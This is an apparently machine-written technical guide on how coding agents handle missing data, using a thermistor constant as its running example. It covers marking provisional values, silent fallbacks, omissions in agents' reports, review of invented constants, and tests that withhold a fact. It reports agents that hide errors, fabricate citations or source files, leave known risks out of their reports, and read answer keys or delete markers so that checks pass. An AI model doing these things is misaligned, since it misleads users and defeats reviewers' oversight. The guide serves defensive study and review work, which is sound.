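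## Marking provisional values in the code and the report

The agent should flag the provisional thermistor data in both the code and its final report, because the person who reads the report may not be the person who releases the firmware. The user sees the report the same day, and the flag in the code stays until someone removes it.

### Four ways to write the thermistor constant

Suppose the agent has searched for the part number without finding it. The examples below are in Python for readability, although firmware is more often in C. The first example is a bare number.

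```python
B = 3950
```

The second adds a comment, which the computer ignores. Programmers use the word TODO to mark unfinished work.

```python
B = 3950  # TODO: check this
```

The third gives the guess a name that identifies it as one, logs a warning each time the code uses it, and stops in any build except a development build.

```python
PROVISIONAL_B = 3950  # kelvin; part number unknown

def thermistor_b(build):
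    if build != "development":
        raise RuntimeError("Thermistor B is a guess. Set it before release.")
    log.warning("Using guessed thermistor B = %s K", PROVISIONAL_B)
    return PROVISIONAL_B
```

The condition is `build != "development"` rather than `build == "production"` so that a missing or misspelled build label stops the program instead of letting the guessed value through. For firmware, this check should run during the release build, because an error on a customer's device comes too late. In C, the `#error` directive can stop the build.

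The fourth version contains no guess. It requires a setting and has no default.

```python
def thermistor_b(settings):
    if "thermistor_b" not in settings:
        raise RuntimeError("thermistor_b is missing. Look up B in the "
                           "data sheet for the part on this board.")
    return settings["thermistor_b"]
```

| Version | Who would notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bare number | Someone who compares it with the parts list | Perhaps after a device overheats |
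| TODO comment | Someone who reads that line or searches for TODO | At any time, or never |
| Provisional value | Developers who read the log, then whoever builds the release | During development, and at the latest before release |
| Required setting | Whoever first starts the program | At the first start |

The last row assumes that the program checks its settings when it starts. If it looks up B only when it first needs a temperature, the error appears later. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari et al., 2026) describes a similar delay in Intel's camera library librealsense. GitHub Copilot replaced a number in a test script with the named constant `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC` but never defined it. The script failed whenever it reached that line, yet the fix came three weeks later.

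The fourth version is also easy to undo. To get the program running, an agent can write `settings.get("thermistor_b", 3950)`, which returns 3950 whenever the setting is absent. It can also put 3950 in the settings file, much as some agents wrote their own `secret.py` in the withheld-integer experiment. The settings file should therefore hold a source beside each value, and the program should reject a value without one. An agent can still invent a source, but a reviewer can check it.

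### Silent fallbacks

A fallback is code that takes over when the main method fails. One written without much thought can disable the fourth version completely.

```python
def temperature():
    try:
        return convert(read_resistance(), thermistor_b(settings))
    except Exception:
        return 25.0
```

The line `except Exception` catches nearly every error, including the one about the missing B. The function then returns 25 °C whatever the true temperature is, so the cut-off at 57 °C never trips. The firmware still starts normally, logs a believable room temperature and passes a test at 25 °C.

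A crash would have been much better here, provided the device stays off when its firmware stops. A crash also leaves an error message that identifies the faulty line. After a silent fallback, the first symptom may be an overheated device, and an investigator has to work backwards through logs of normal readings.

Zero is a particularly bad default because it is often a valid value. If the code returns a card fee of 0 when a database query fails, the rest of the program can't distinguish the failure from a free transaction.

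Sean Goedecke, in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, gives the example of a project to group wiki pages by topic. The Louvain method, which finds clusters in a network, is suitable for this. In Goedecke's experience, an agent asked to build such a system usually adds a simpler method in case Louvain fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. The user may then not know which method produced the groups.

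Goedecke finds this most frustrating in prototypes, where people judge an idea by its results and rarely read the code line by line. If Louvain failed every time, they would unknowingly be evaluating alphabetical order. A prototype is usually better without a fallback. If it has one, the program should print how many results came from each method.

There is moderate evidence that agents hide errors more often than people do. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, used an automatic scanner to compare 955 files attributed to AI with 955 files by people, matched by language and size. The AI files averaged 0.435 serious findings each, and the human files 0.242. The largest gap was in error handling that hides failures, with 263 findings in the AI files and 185 in the human files. Scattered fallbacks were about equally common, with 33 and 35 findings. The study supports the complaint about hidden errors better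 than the complaint about fallbacks, although the scanner may miss fallbacks of the Louvain kind.

Parris also built the scanner. Its results depend on the sample. In an earlier pilot with 100 Python files in each group, the rates were almost the same (0.11 and 0.12 per file), but in the larger comparison the AI rate for Python was more than double the other group's.

Liu and colleagues had far more data but did not compare AI assistants with human programmers. They examined 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) by AI assistants and found 484,366 issues. The most common kind, with 41,374 cases, was error handling that catches too much. In one case, Claude Code wrote `except: pass` around the code that loads a data file in the web-archiving program ArchiveBox. If the file was damaged, the program continued without the data and reported no error. The code was fixed within hours.

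Goedecke guesses that the habit comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, because code with a fallback is more likely to succeed. Parris proposes much the same explanation, but neither tested it. A fair test would compare the same model before and after that training.

Tests often miss the error-handling code that agents write. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that tests missed 81.0% of the Python lines that agents had added inside error-handling blocks. The figure for Java was 86.0%, though the Java sample had only 43 lines. The Python figure partly reflects a general lack of tests, since tests also missed 63.1% of ordinary assignments.

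The same problem affects stubs. Tests missed 82.3% of the Python statements that raise an error, and a marked stub is such a statement. An agent that writes the fourth version should add a test that removes `thermistor_b` from the settings, calls `temperature()` and expects the error. That test would fail if someone added the 25 °C fallback.

### Fallbacks for services that must continue

Some programs should keep running when a data source fails. Suppose an online shop converts prices with an exchange rate from an outside service. If the service goes down for an hour, using that morning's rate may make prices wrong by a fraction of a percent, while closing the shop would lose every sale in that hour.

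The review criteria in *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software engineering agents, allow fallbacks for expected failures but warn against swallowing unexpected ones. The exchange-rate function below follows that rule.

```python
def exchange_rate():
    try:
        return Rate(fetch_rate(), source="live")
    except ConnectionError:
        if saved.age_hours > 24:
            raise
        log.error("Rate service down; using rate from %s hours ago",
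                  saved.age_hours)
        return Rate(saved.value, source="saved")
```

The function catches only connection errors, so a misspelled name elsewhere in it still causes a crash. It stops using the saved rate after 24 hours, a limit the shop's owner should choose. It returns the source with the rate, so the rest of the program can distinguish a live rate from a saved one.

*LACUNA* (2026), a system in which running programs request missing code from a language model, offers a similar choice. By default, a failed request raises an error. A second form of the request returns an object that holds either the result or the diagnostics, and the program can inspect it. The paper also notes a drawback of the default. A `try` block around one request catches failures from any requests nested inside it, even unrelated ones, just as the thermistor's fallback caught the error about B.

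None of this makes a fallback visible unless someone looks, so the shop could show staff a notice while it uses a saved rate and alert an engineer if the outage lasts more than an hour.

A saved exchange rate is also a real value that was correct a few hours ago, whereas the program has no earlier correct B for the thermistor. Fallbacks are suitable when a program has temporarily lost access to a fact, but rarely when nobody has supplied it yet.

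### What a good marker contains

If the agent writes only "TODO: check this", the next developer has to repeat its search. A more useful marker includes what is missing, where the value would come from, what happens if the guess is wrong, and who can supply the real value.

```python
# PROVISIONAL thermistor-b
# Missing: B constant of the thermistor on this board.
# Guess:   3950 K. Another common part has 3435 K.
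# Source:  data sheet for the part number, which is not in the repository.
# Effect:  with a 3435 part, the 57 °C cut-off trips at 62.4 °C.
# Ask:     the hardware team, who ordered the parts.
```

The effect line helps a person decide whether to deal with the marker today. The first line has a fixed word that a script can find and a label that the report can repeat. The agent should include the facts in the comment even if it also opens a ticket, because the ticket may move or the link to it may stop working.

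Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes a Good TODO Comment?*, studied 2,863 TODO notes in 53 popular Java projects and rated about 47% of them as poor. Typical poor notes were "TODO fix me" and a bare link to a ticket. Developers took an average of 120 days to resolve a note that described a specific task and 271 days to resolve one that described a vague task. Among the notes that developers removed, they deleted 29% of the poor ones and 6% of the good ones without doing the work.

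However, developers were only slightly more likely to resolve clear notes (15.7%) than unclear ones (13.2%), a difference that chance could explain.

### How long notes stay in the code

Researchers call these notes self-admitted technical debt, meaning comments in which developers admit that code is unfinished or second-best. According to *Automating the Removal of Obsolete TODO Comments* (2021), the first study of such notes found that developers removed between 26.3% and 63.5% of them.

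In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) traced notes through the histories of 477 projects, a third of them built around large language models. In the LLM projects, 49.1% of the notes disappeared, and the median note lasted 553 days, compared with 776 days in ordinary software.

Those percentages are much higher than the 14.5% that Wang and colleagues found, partly because Wang and colleagues counted only notes whose work someone had done, while Selvanayagam and colleagues counted every note that disappeared. Their detector was also unreliable. Of the 377 detected comments they read, 44% were not admissions of debt.

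Selvanayagam and colleagues also report that developers removed the first note in a file only 4.2% of the time. The paper's file-level figures look doubtful, though. It gives a median wait of 1,144 days before a file's first note in the language-model projects, but those projects date from November 2022 or later, and data collection ended only about 1,100 days after November 2022. If the removal rate is accurate, it is alarming for agents, because they often create new files.

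A note can also disappear while the problem remains. *Wait For It* (2019) cites a finding that 20% to 50% of removals were accidental and happened when developers deleted a whole class or method. In the thermistor example, the worst case is that someone deletes the comment but keeps 3950, which turns the second version into the first.

People write most of these notes. Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, studied developers' comments on AI-written code. In 81 of the 6,540 comments that mentioned an AI tool, the developer also admitted a shortcoming, and in 34 of those the developer was unsure about the code. One reads "generated by ChatGPT, don't know how reasonable this is". In another, the developer asks the reader to check "the fields" but doesn't say what to check them against.

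None of these studies measured how long agents' own markers last. The closest evidence is from Liu and colleagues, who found that 22.7% of the issues AI assistants had introduced were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 22.8% for issues more than nine months old, so older issues were no more likely to have been removed.

### Blocking the release

Since reminders are so easy to ignore, the release process should stop while a marker remains. A short script can do this.

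```sh
git grep -n "PROVISIONAL" -- src config
case $? in
  0) echo "Release blocked: provisional values remain."; exit 1 ;;
  1) echo "No provisional values found." ;;
  *) echo "Release blocked: the search failed."; exit 1 ;;
esac
```

`git grep` searches the project and returns 0 if it finds the word, 1 if it doesn't, and another number if the search itself fails. A simpler script that blocked the release only on 0 would allow it after a failed search, which is another silent fallback. The team should also test the script by adding a marker and trying to release, because a misspelled folder name produces the same result as a clean project.

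An agent told to make the release pass could defeat this check by deleting the word. A stronger design keeps all reference data in one file, with a source for each value, and blocks the release if any source is missing or says "guess".

Projects that release every change automatically need to run the check before they accept a change, while projects that seldom release can use a deadline instead. Wang and colleagues mention todo_or_die, a tool that makes a program fail once a note's date has passed. Failing this way is reasonable on a developer's machine but a bad idea in firmware that customers already use.

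Wang and colleagues also note that some projects don't allow TODO comments in published code. Such a ban may lead an agent to leave a provisional number unmarked. A better rule would require a real value with a source.

### What agents leave out of their reports

A marker in the code may go unread for months. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project) have no record of human review. Even when someone reviews the change, they may not act on the marker. The final report is therefore the agent's best chance to tell the user about the missing data.

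In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an agent's work its reports convey. They told agents to work on 37 real issues in Python projects in four stages: investigate, write a fix, test it and report, and assess the remaining risk. After each stage, a language model used the full record to write questions about the work so far, such as what had failed and why. The researchers kept 4,799 questions and compared how well a reader could answer them from different material.

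| What the reader had | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports and the user's instructions | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The reader was also a language model, and partly correct answers earned half credit. The agents scored 93.6% when the researchers asked them the questions, so the missing information was available to them when they wrote their reports.

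The gap remained even when the repair succeeded. For the 30 fixes that passed hidden tests, readers scored 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the full record at the final stage, just after the instruction to assess risk. In one repair to Django, a web framework, the agent had worked out that some sites could return a server error after a user changed their password and then used another device, but its reports did not mention this.

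Often the report mentioned the topic but gave too little detail. Two people examined a sample of the lost information. One attributed 55% of the gap to such mentions and 42% to complete omissions, and the other attributed 59% and 34%. When the researchers added a bare mention of the missing fact to a report, readers did no better. Adding the evidence raised scores by 18.9 points compared with the bare mention, though this figure is on the high side because the researchers could see the correct answer when they chose the evidence.

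Reports don't necessarily have to be longer. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, scores rose by about eight points.

The tasks behind these results were not a random sample and leaned towards easier ones. One model, HY4-preview, wrote the questions, answered them and did much of the grading, although a separate set of questions and grades from DeepSeek produced a similar gap of 39.8 points. Many questions concerned details a user may not need, but the gap was still 36.1 points among questions that two models both judged relevant to supervision. The study did not look specifically at guessed values.

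Given the 93.6% figure, the user can take a simple precaution by asking the agent, "Which values in this code did you not find in a file or a document?" It's best to ask before closing the session, because a new one won't have the record of the work.

### A model report for the thermistor

Suppose the agent chose the fourth version. Its report could read as follows.

> The temperature cut-off is unfinished because the thermistor's B constant is missing. Until it is set, the firmware stops at start-up and the device stays off. I found no part number in the repository, its history or the settings files. Common parts have B = 3950 or 3435, and with the wrong value the cut-off could trip at 62.4 °C instead of 57 °C. I need the part number from the parts list or the invoice, or you can set `thermistor_b` and its source in `config/sensor.toml`. The conversion agrees with published tables to within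 half a degree for a 3950 part at 55 °C and a 3435 part at 60 °C, but I have not tested the cut-off on your board.

The gap comes first because readers may not reach a limitations section, a problem Yang and colleagues saw in their research tasks. With this report, unlike a bare mention such as "The B value may need checking," the user can learn what is missing, where the agent looked, how bad a mistake would be, and what to do next without opening the code.

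If the agent had used the third version, only the first and fourth lines would need to change much. The first could read, "The temperature cut-off works, but it uses a guessed B of 3950 and must not go into a release." In the fourth, the agent would ask the user to replace the guess.

### When a stub is a way of avoiding work

A reasonable objection to stubs is that an agent that can write "missing" and stop may do so whenever a task is hard, even though the user wanted working firmware.

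There is a simple test for this. If someone supplies the missing value and nothing else, does the code work? The fourth version passes, because the agent has written the conversion, the cut-off and the tests, and the user only has to enter a number. Compare this stub:

```python
def temperature():
    raise NotImplementedError("Needs thermistor data")
```

The stub stops with an error that seems to attribute the failure to the missing B, but supplying B would not make it work. The agent knew the formula and could have written everything except one number. Leaving a stub is also evasive if the part number was in the repository and the agent didn't look for it, so the report should list where the agent searched.

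Some stubs don't stop the program when they are called. Al Mujahid and Imran show one attributed to Gemini, since commented out, that only printed "TODO implement me". A program that called it would have received an empty result and carried on.

The description of a change matters as much as the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) studies agents' pull requests whose descriptions don't match what the code does, which researchers call message-code inconsistency. Even a clearly marked stub becomes misleading if the pull request says only "Adds over-temperature protection". An accurate description would be "Adds over-temperature protection; needs thermistor B before it will run".

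Incomplete work is an uncommon reason for rejecting agents' changes. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests and attributed 15 to incomplete implementations and 19 to incorrect ones. It puts changes that contain only setup or scaffolding in a separate category. The study looked only at rejected changes, and an unnoticed stub may well have been accepted, so these counts don't show that stubs are harmless.

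A user who worries that an agent will use stubs to avoid work can write instructions that limit them. For example, the user can allow a stub only for a named fact that the agent has searched for and couldn't find, and require the agent to finish and test everything that doesn't depend on that fact.

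## Why reviewers miss invented values, and how to check for them

If an agent guesses a value without marking it as a guess, the reviewer has to catch any error. But a reviewer can follow every line of the code, find no mistake in the reasoning, and still approve a wrong number.

### Why the number looks right

Suppose the agent has guessed B and submits this code.

```python
# B constant from the manufacturer's data sheet, rev. 2.1, section 4.3
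THERMISTOR_B = 3950.0  # kelvin, tolerance 1%

def to_celsius(r):
    inverse_t = 1 / 298.15 + math.log(r / 10_000) / THERMISTOR_B
    return 1 / inverse_t - 273.15

def test_to_celsius():
    assert abs(to_celsius(10_000) - 25.0) < 0.1
    assert abs(to_celsius(3_000) - 54.8) < 0.1
```

The reviewer can catch a mistake in the logic by comparing the formula with a textbook and checking that the units agree. For instance, if the last line of the function added 273.15 instead of subtracting it, a room at 25 °C would come out at 571 °C. But the code would be just as consistent with 3435 as it is with 3950. Running it doesn't help either, just as it didn't for the 18% of fictional-name failures in which the code itself was real.

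The number looks researched because it has a unit and a tolerance, and the comment cites a revision and section of a data sheet. A person who writes such details probably has the document open, since making up a section number takes effort and gains nothing, but a language model can write them without any document. Kimi did this when it credited its centrifuge speed to a "literature correlation". Precise digits are no better evidence, because a model can write 3947 as easily as 4000. Such details can fool automatic graders as well as people.

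The tests add false assurance because the agent calculated the 54.8 in the second test from the same guess that produced the constant and the comment, so all three agree even if the guess is wrong. The tests pass whichever part is on the board, so if a reviewer thought there was a 60% chance that 3950 was right, the passing tests should not change that estimate.

Comments also make programmers more willing to use AI-written code. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) asked 173 programmers to solve a JavaScript problem, then showed them an AI-written solution that had comments for only some of them. Those who saw comments copied more of the solution, and expertise made no clear difference. The experiment didn't measure missed errors, so it doesn't show how many people a false comment would mislead.

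### How people read AI-written code

People look at code for longer when it is labeled as AI-written. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled parts of it as the output of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. Each part had the label for only some participants, so the label was the only difference between the versions they saw.

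Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at labeled code, with the largest increase for more complex code. But the distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, stayed about the same. The researchers had planted faults in every file, including a temperature converter, but did not record which faults people found. Extra time seems unlikely to help much with an invented constant such as 3950, because the reviewer still has nothing to compare it with.

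The labels also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Reading the prompt is a good habit for checking values, because if it doesn't mention B, the reviewer knows that 3950 didn't come from the prompt.

In an earlier eye-tracking study, Tang and colleagues observed 28 people as they checked and repaired code from a language model. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), participants could not reliably recognize machine-written code without help. Khojah and colleagues report that those who knew its origin searched more and looked back and forth more often between code and comments. In the thermistor change, comparing the two would only confirm that the comment and the constant agree. Khojah and colleagues also cite an experiment in which reviewers who believed a machine had written a patch shifted their attention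 from the code to the tests. This would be a poor strategy if the agent wrote the tests from the same guess.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human ones. They relied less on test coverage and more on their own reasoning. For AI-written changes, 55.2% considered reasoning through the critical cases sufficient for approval, compared with 28.5% for human changes. Distrusting the tests is sensible, but reviewers can't work out the B value of an unknown part by reasoning.

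The survey also found that 43.9% of respondents would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. This caution protects a project only when the reviewer has doubts, and a comment that cites a data sheet may remove them. The answers are also self-reported, and reviewers may be less strict when they are busy.

GitHub records of how often people review agents' code are hard to interpret. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 toward the rate for human pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026. The 61.4% figure in the previous section is much higher, perhaps because it covers different projects and dates.

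Even when someone reviews the change, it may be the person who requested it. In 40.1% of agent pull requests, the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine the change, while the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. That developer may know which thermistor is on the board, but may also share the agent's assumption. Whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether this developer counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, so it is unclear whether human oversight is getting stronger.

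Reviewers tend to comment on things they can judge from the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) analyzes 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests, in which reviewers often raised documentation, refactoring, style, testing and security. The thermistor change could have no problems in any of these areas and still use the wrong B value.

### Starting from a machine-written review

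Many teams now have an AI tool review a change before a person does. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how this affects the person's review. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and analyzed 72 reviews by 29 developers. In a third of the reviews, the developer had no earlier review to work from. In another third, the developer started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4). In the rest, the developer started from a review that listed every planted problem, and the researchers presented that review as automatically generated.

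| Starting point | Average number of problems reported | Planted problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 50% (median) |
| ChatGPT's review | 11.8 | 50% (median) |
| Review listing every planted problem | 9.6 | Usually 100% |

Reviewers who used ChatGPT listed more problems, but the additional ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of problems from 1 to 3, and the extra problems found by ChatGPT averaged 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones. Reviews with ChatGPT took just as long as those without it.

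The likely explanation is that the automatic review directed the developers' attention. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers who were given them added few of the others. They mostly commented on the lines flagged in ChatGPT's review, while developers who started without one covered more varied parts of the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the automatic review only after they have finished their own.

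Current models would find more of the planted problems than GPT-4 did. But a better tool could also give reviewers more reason not to look beyond its comments. If it comments on everything in the thermistor change except 3950, the reviewer may never consider that number.

### Is this automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the open challenges for AI-assisted review but doesn't measure it.

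The experiments only partly support this. Developers in the ChatGPT experiment kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT had reported, but many of those problems were probably valid, so keeping them wasn't necessarily a mistake. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) is a better test because its 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed revision that was sometimes incorrect. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Whether the revision was labeled as written by a person or an AI had no statistically supported effect.

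People therefore do approve wrong changes, especially in difficult code, but there is little evidence that machine authorship is the reason. Labeling a change as machine-written may make reviewers slightly more suspicious. Rahman and colleagues describe a study in which 37 students accepted changes a little less often when they were labeled that way. They also describe an experiment with 47 participants in which those who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. That result is closer to automation bias, but the experiment tested writing code, not reviewing it.

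Labeling each value with its source gives reviewers something to check when they look for invented values. A general "written by AI" label is not enough, because it doesn't show where any particular value came from.

### Tests with planted wrong values

None of these studies planted invented constants and measured how many people noticed them, and possibly no published study has. The nearest case is one of the problems that Tufano and colleagues planted, a program that used base 8 to write hexadecimal numbers. ChatGPT's review missed it, but the paper gives no separate detection rate for people. This error is also easier to notice than a wrong B, because a reader can tell from the word "hexadecimal" that the base should be 16.

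*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) provides closer evidence for AI reviewers. Zietsman planted errors that violated only an outside rule. Four AI tools reviewed five functions containing such errors five times each, without seeing the rules. The table shows how many times each tool found the error.

| Planted error | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
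| Start of the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel error most resembles an invented constant. The function required a reserve of 45 minutes for jets and 30 for piston aircraft, while the international rule is the reverse. In all five runs, Claude not only missed the error but stated that the swapped values were the official ones.

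Some wrong numbers are easier to catch because programmers know them as common mistakes. In an earlier experiment by Zietsman, Claude always noticed when an insurance calculation assumed that every year has 365 days. An AI reviewer can therefore catch a wrong value if it remembers the right one or recognizes a familiar error, but neither will help with the thermistor on a private circuit board.

In that experiment, the functions' descriptions originally stated the correct rules, and Claude could find the errors by comparing the code with the descriptions. Zietsman removed the rules because they gave the answers away, but a reviewer on a real project needs such rules. The rules have to come from a real document, or the reviewer will be comparing one guess with another.

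These experiments were very small and used errors designed to test Zietsman's hypothesis, not errors sampled from real projects, so the counts can't be used as general detection rates.

A team could measure its own reviewers by planting wrong values in copies of real changes, but a handful of test cases won't be enough. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared four AI review setups on eight cases and concluded that the design could not show a difference between them. To show one, two setups would have to differ on at least six cases, all in the same direction, because even a five-to-none split would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

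### How well AI reviewers find real bugs

AI reviewers have become good at finding bugs in general. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark built from bugs that people had confirmed in real projects. It contains 1,000 changes from public projects and 800 from two private repositories at one company. The AI reviewers examined each change without being told that it contained a bug.

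On the public changes, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. Current agents probably do better, since the newest models in the test date from July 2026.

Results were up to 25.5% worse on the private code. One reason is that a reviewer could see 46.1% of the public bugs in the changed lines alone, but only 22.8% of the private ones. The odds of finding a bug were about 2.6 times as high when it was visible in those lines. CRBugBench doesn't report invented values separately, but a wrong B belongs with the harder bugs because it isn't visible in the changed lines.

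Across six leading models, the agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching. Only 8% of their actions ran code, and an agent has to run the thermistor function to see what it returns at 55 °C.

Agents also sometimes trusted false statements. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description both said it worked as intended. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 used the faulty line as its standard for judging the rest of the file. A comment that credits 3950 to a data sheet could mislead an agent in the same way.

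A small case study, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), found a similar tendency to leave numbers unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 had to explain and rewrite JavaScript that contained misleading names and shortened mathematical constants. In readable code, the model corrected the wrong names by following the calculations, but kept 6.283 as the value of 2π and only noted that it was approximate. It also kept shortened constants in deliberately scrambled code.

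This is weak evidence about review. The test on readable code ran only once, and 6.283 is wrong by just 0.003%, so leaving it alone may have been reasonable. But the contrast with the names is expected, because a reviewer can use the surrounding calculation to see that a name is wrong, while a slightly wrong number fits the calculation as well as the correct one.

### A review procedure for the thermistor

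The reviewer should check where values come from before reading the logic or opening an automatic review. Nobody seems to have tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step adds something an ordinary reading lacks.

The first step is to list every new literal (a number or piece of text written directly in the code) and every new name. This command finds the added lines that contain a digit, assuming the project's main branch is called `main`.

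```sh
git diff -U0 main...HEAD | grep -E '^\+([^+].*)?[0-9]'
```

It misses column names, package names and numbers written as words, so the reviewer has to look for those separately.

A large change may contain hundreds of literals, but most need little attention. Reviewers should focus on values that could be wrong while the code still looks right, such as a tax threshold or a sensor constant. A wrong number of seconds in a minute would be easy to spot. If time is short, reviewers should start with values that affect safety or money.

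The second step is to find a source for each value on the list. For the change above, the result might look like this.

| New item | Where the reviewer looks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 298.15 and 10,000 | Project files | Both are there |
| 273.15 | Definition of the Celsius scale | Correct |
| `math.log` | Python documentation | Natural logarithm, as the formula requires |
| 3950 | The data sheet cited in the comment | No data sheet in the repository, and no part number to find one |
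| 54.8 in the test | The same data sheet | No source apart from the agent's calculation |

A citation counts only if the reviewer can open the document and find the value. Asking the agent whether it is sure is not enough, because it may defend a wrong value, as Claude did with the swapped fuel reserves. The document should also predate the change or come from outside the project, since an agent can write its own source file, as Haiku did with `secret.py`.

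An AI reviewer could help with this step if it has to quote the file and line where each value appears, or write "no source". The human reviewer can then check the quotations quickly. The aim is to make the model search for each value instead of remembering it, though it may still miss some.

The third step is to recompute at least one result from independent data. Suppose the hardware team finds an invoice for the 3435 part. Its data sheet gives a resistance of 3.020 kΩ at 60 °C. With the agent's B, a calculator gives

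1/T = 1/298.15 + ln(3,020/10,000)/3950 = 0.0030509

so T is 327.8 K, or 54.6 °C. The firmware would leave the device running at 60 °C, three degrees above the cut-off. With B = 3435, the same calculation gives 59.6 °C, which is close to the data sheet.

The fourth step is to turn that calculation into a test at a temperature away from the reference point. The agent's test at 25 °C can stay, but it doesn't check B. The reviewer should replace the test at 54.8 °C with one whose expected answer comes from the data sheet.

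```python
def test_against_data_sheet():
    # 3.020 kΩ at 60 °C, from the data sheet for the part on the invoice
    assert abs(to_celsius(3_020) - 60.0) < 1.0
```

This test fails with 3950 and passes with 3435.

If nobody can find the invoice, the reviewer should treat 3950 as a missing value, however plausible it looks. The reviewer doesn't have to prove it wrong, and it may well be right. The agent should replace it with the required setting from the previous section and remove the comment about the data sheet.

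## Testing whether an agent flags what it lacks

A reviewer has much less to search for when the agent reports what information it is missing. To test how reliably an agent does this, a team can take a task the agent can finish, remove one required fact, and record what happens. Most of the effort goes into making sure the fact is really gone.

### Removing one fact

To make the thermistor task a usable test, the tester should invent a part and draw its B at random, for example 3612 from the range 3300 to 4100. If the hidden answer is a common value such as 3950, an agent may guess it by luck, and its code will look just like that of an agent that found the data sheet. With a random B, a guess has about one chance in 800 of being right. If 3612 turns up in a run where B should be missing, the agent has almost certainly found a leaked copy.

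Invented names need more care because a model may work them out by analogy. Mohammadi and colleagues made up a JavaScript library, Flareforge, that borrowed a pattern common in two other languages. Models from five families had never seen the library, but they usually scored 3 out of 12 when converting code to its new version. A tester can detect this kind of guessing by first running the task without any project files.

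Next, the tester has to remove the value from everywhere the agent can reach, including places where it appears only indirectly. Consider this test:

```python
assert abs(to_celsius(3_000) - 57.9) < 0.1
```

A test that expects 57.9 °C at 3 kΩ doesn't mention the thermistor's B constant, but an agent can put those two values into the thermistor formula and solve for B, which gives 3612. The agent therefore must not be able to read the tests.

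Searching the folder for "3612" isn't enough either, because Git compresses old versions of files and Python's cache files store numbers in binary form. It is easier to copy the source files to a new folder, without caches, logs or earlier results, and start a new Git history there. The agent must also be unable to read anything outside that folder. Mohammadi and colleagues discarded runs from four earlier versions of their restricted environment, in which agents could read answer keys, other tasks, files from earlier trials or the scripts that generated the tasks. They also stopped showing test names, because these revealed some of the rules.

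The instructions can also reveal that something is missing. In an early version of their experiment on project standards, Mohammadi and colleagues deleted the standard but still told agents to reread it. They realized that this measured how agents handle a reference to a missing file, so they rebuilt the experiment and reported only the new runs. The instruction "Use the B value in `parts.csv`" would have the same effect if the tester had removed that value from the file. Tests like these are legitimate but probably easier, and their results shouldn't be mixed with those from tests whose instructions don't point to the missing data.

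### Matched controls and repeated runs

A matched control is the same task with the missing fact included. Here, the thermistor's row in the parts list ends with "B = 3612 K" in the control, and the withheld version omits that value. In the control, the agent should use 3612 without asking anyone.

If the agent can't finish the control, its failure on the withheld version may be unrelated to B. The control also identifies agents that flag everything. Dasu and colleagues built their 91 solvable requests this way, for example by replacing a nonexistent Rust package with a real one that does the same job.

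Yang and colleagues include no such controls in their 33 tasks. An agent that quit every task with an explanation would get a perfect score, even though they warn against agents that stop too readily.

A second control could put B in a data sheet in the `docs` folder instead of the parts list. An agent that finds B in the parts list but asks for it here isn't searching far enough.

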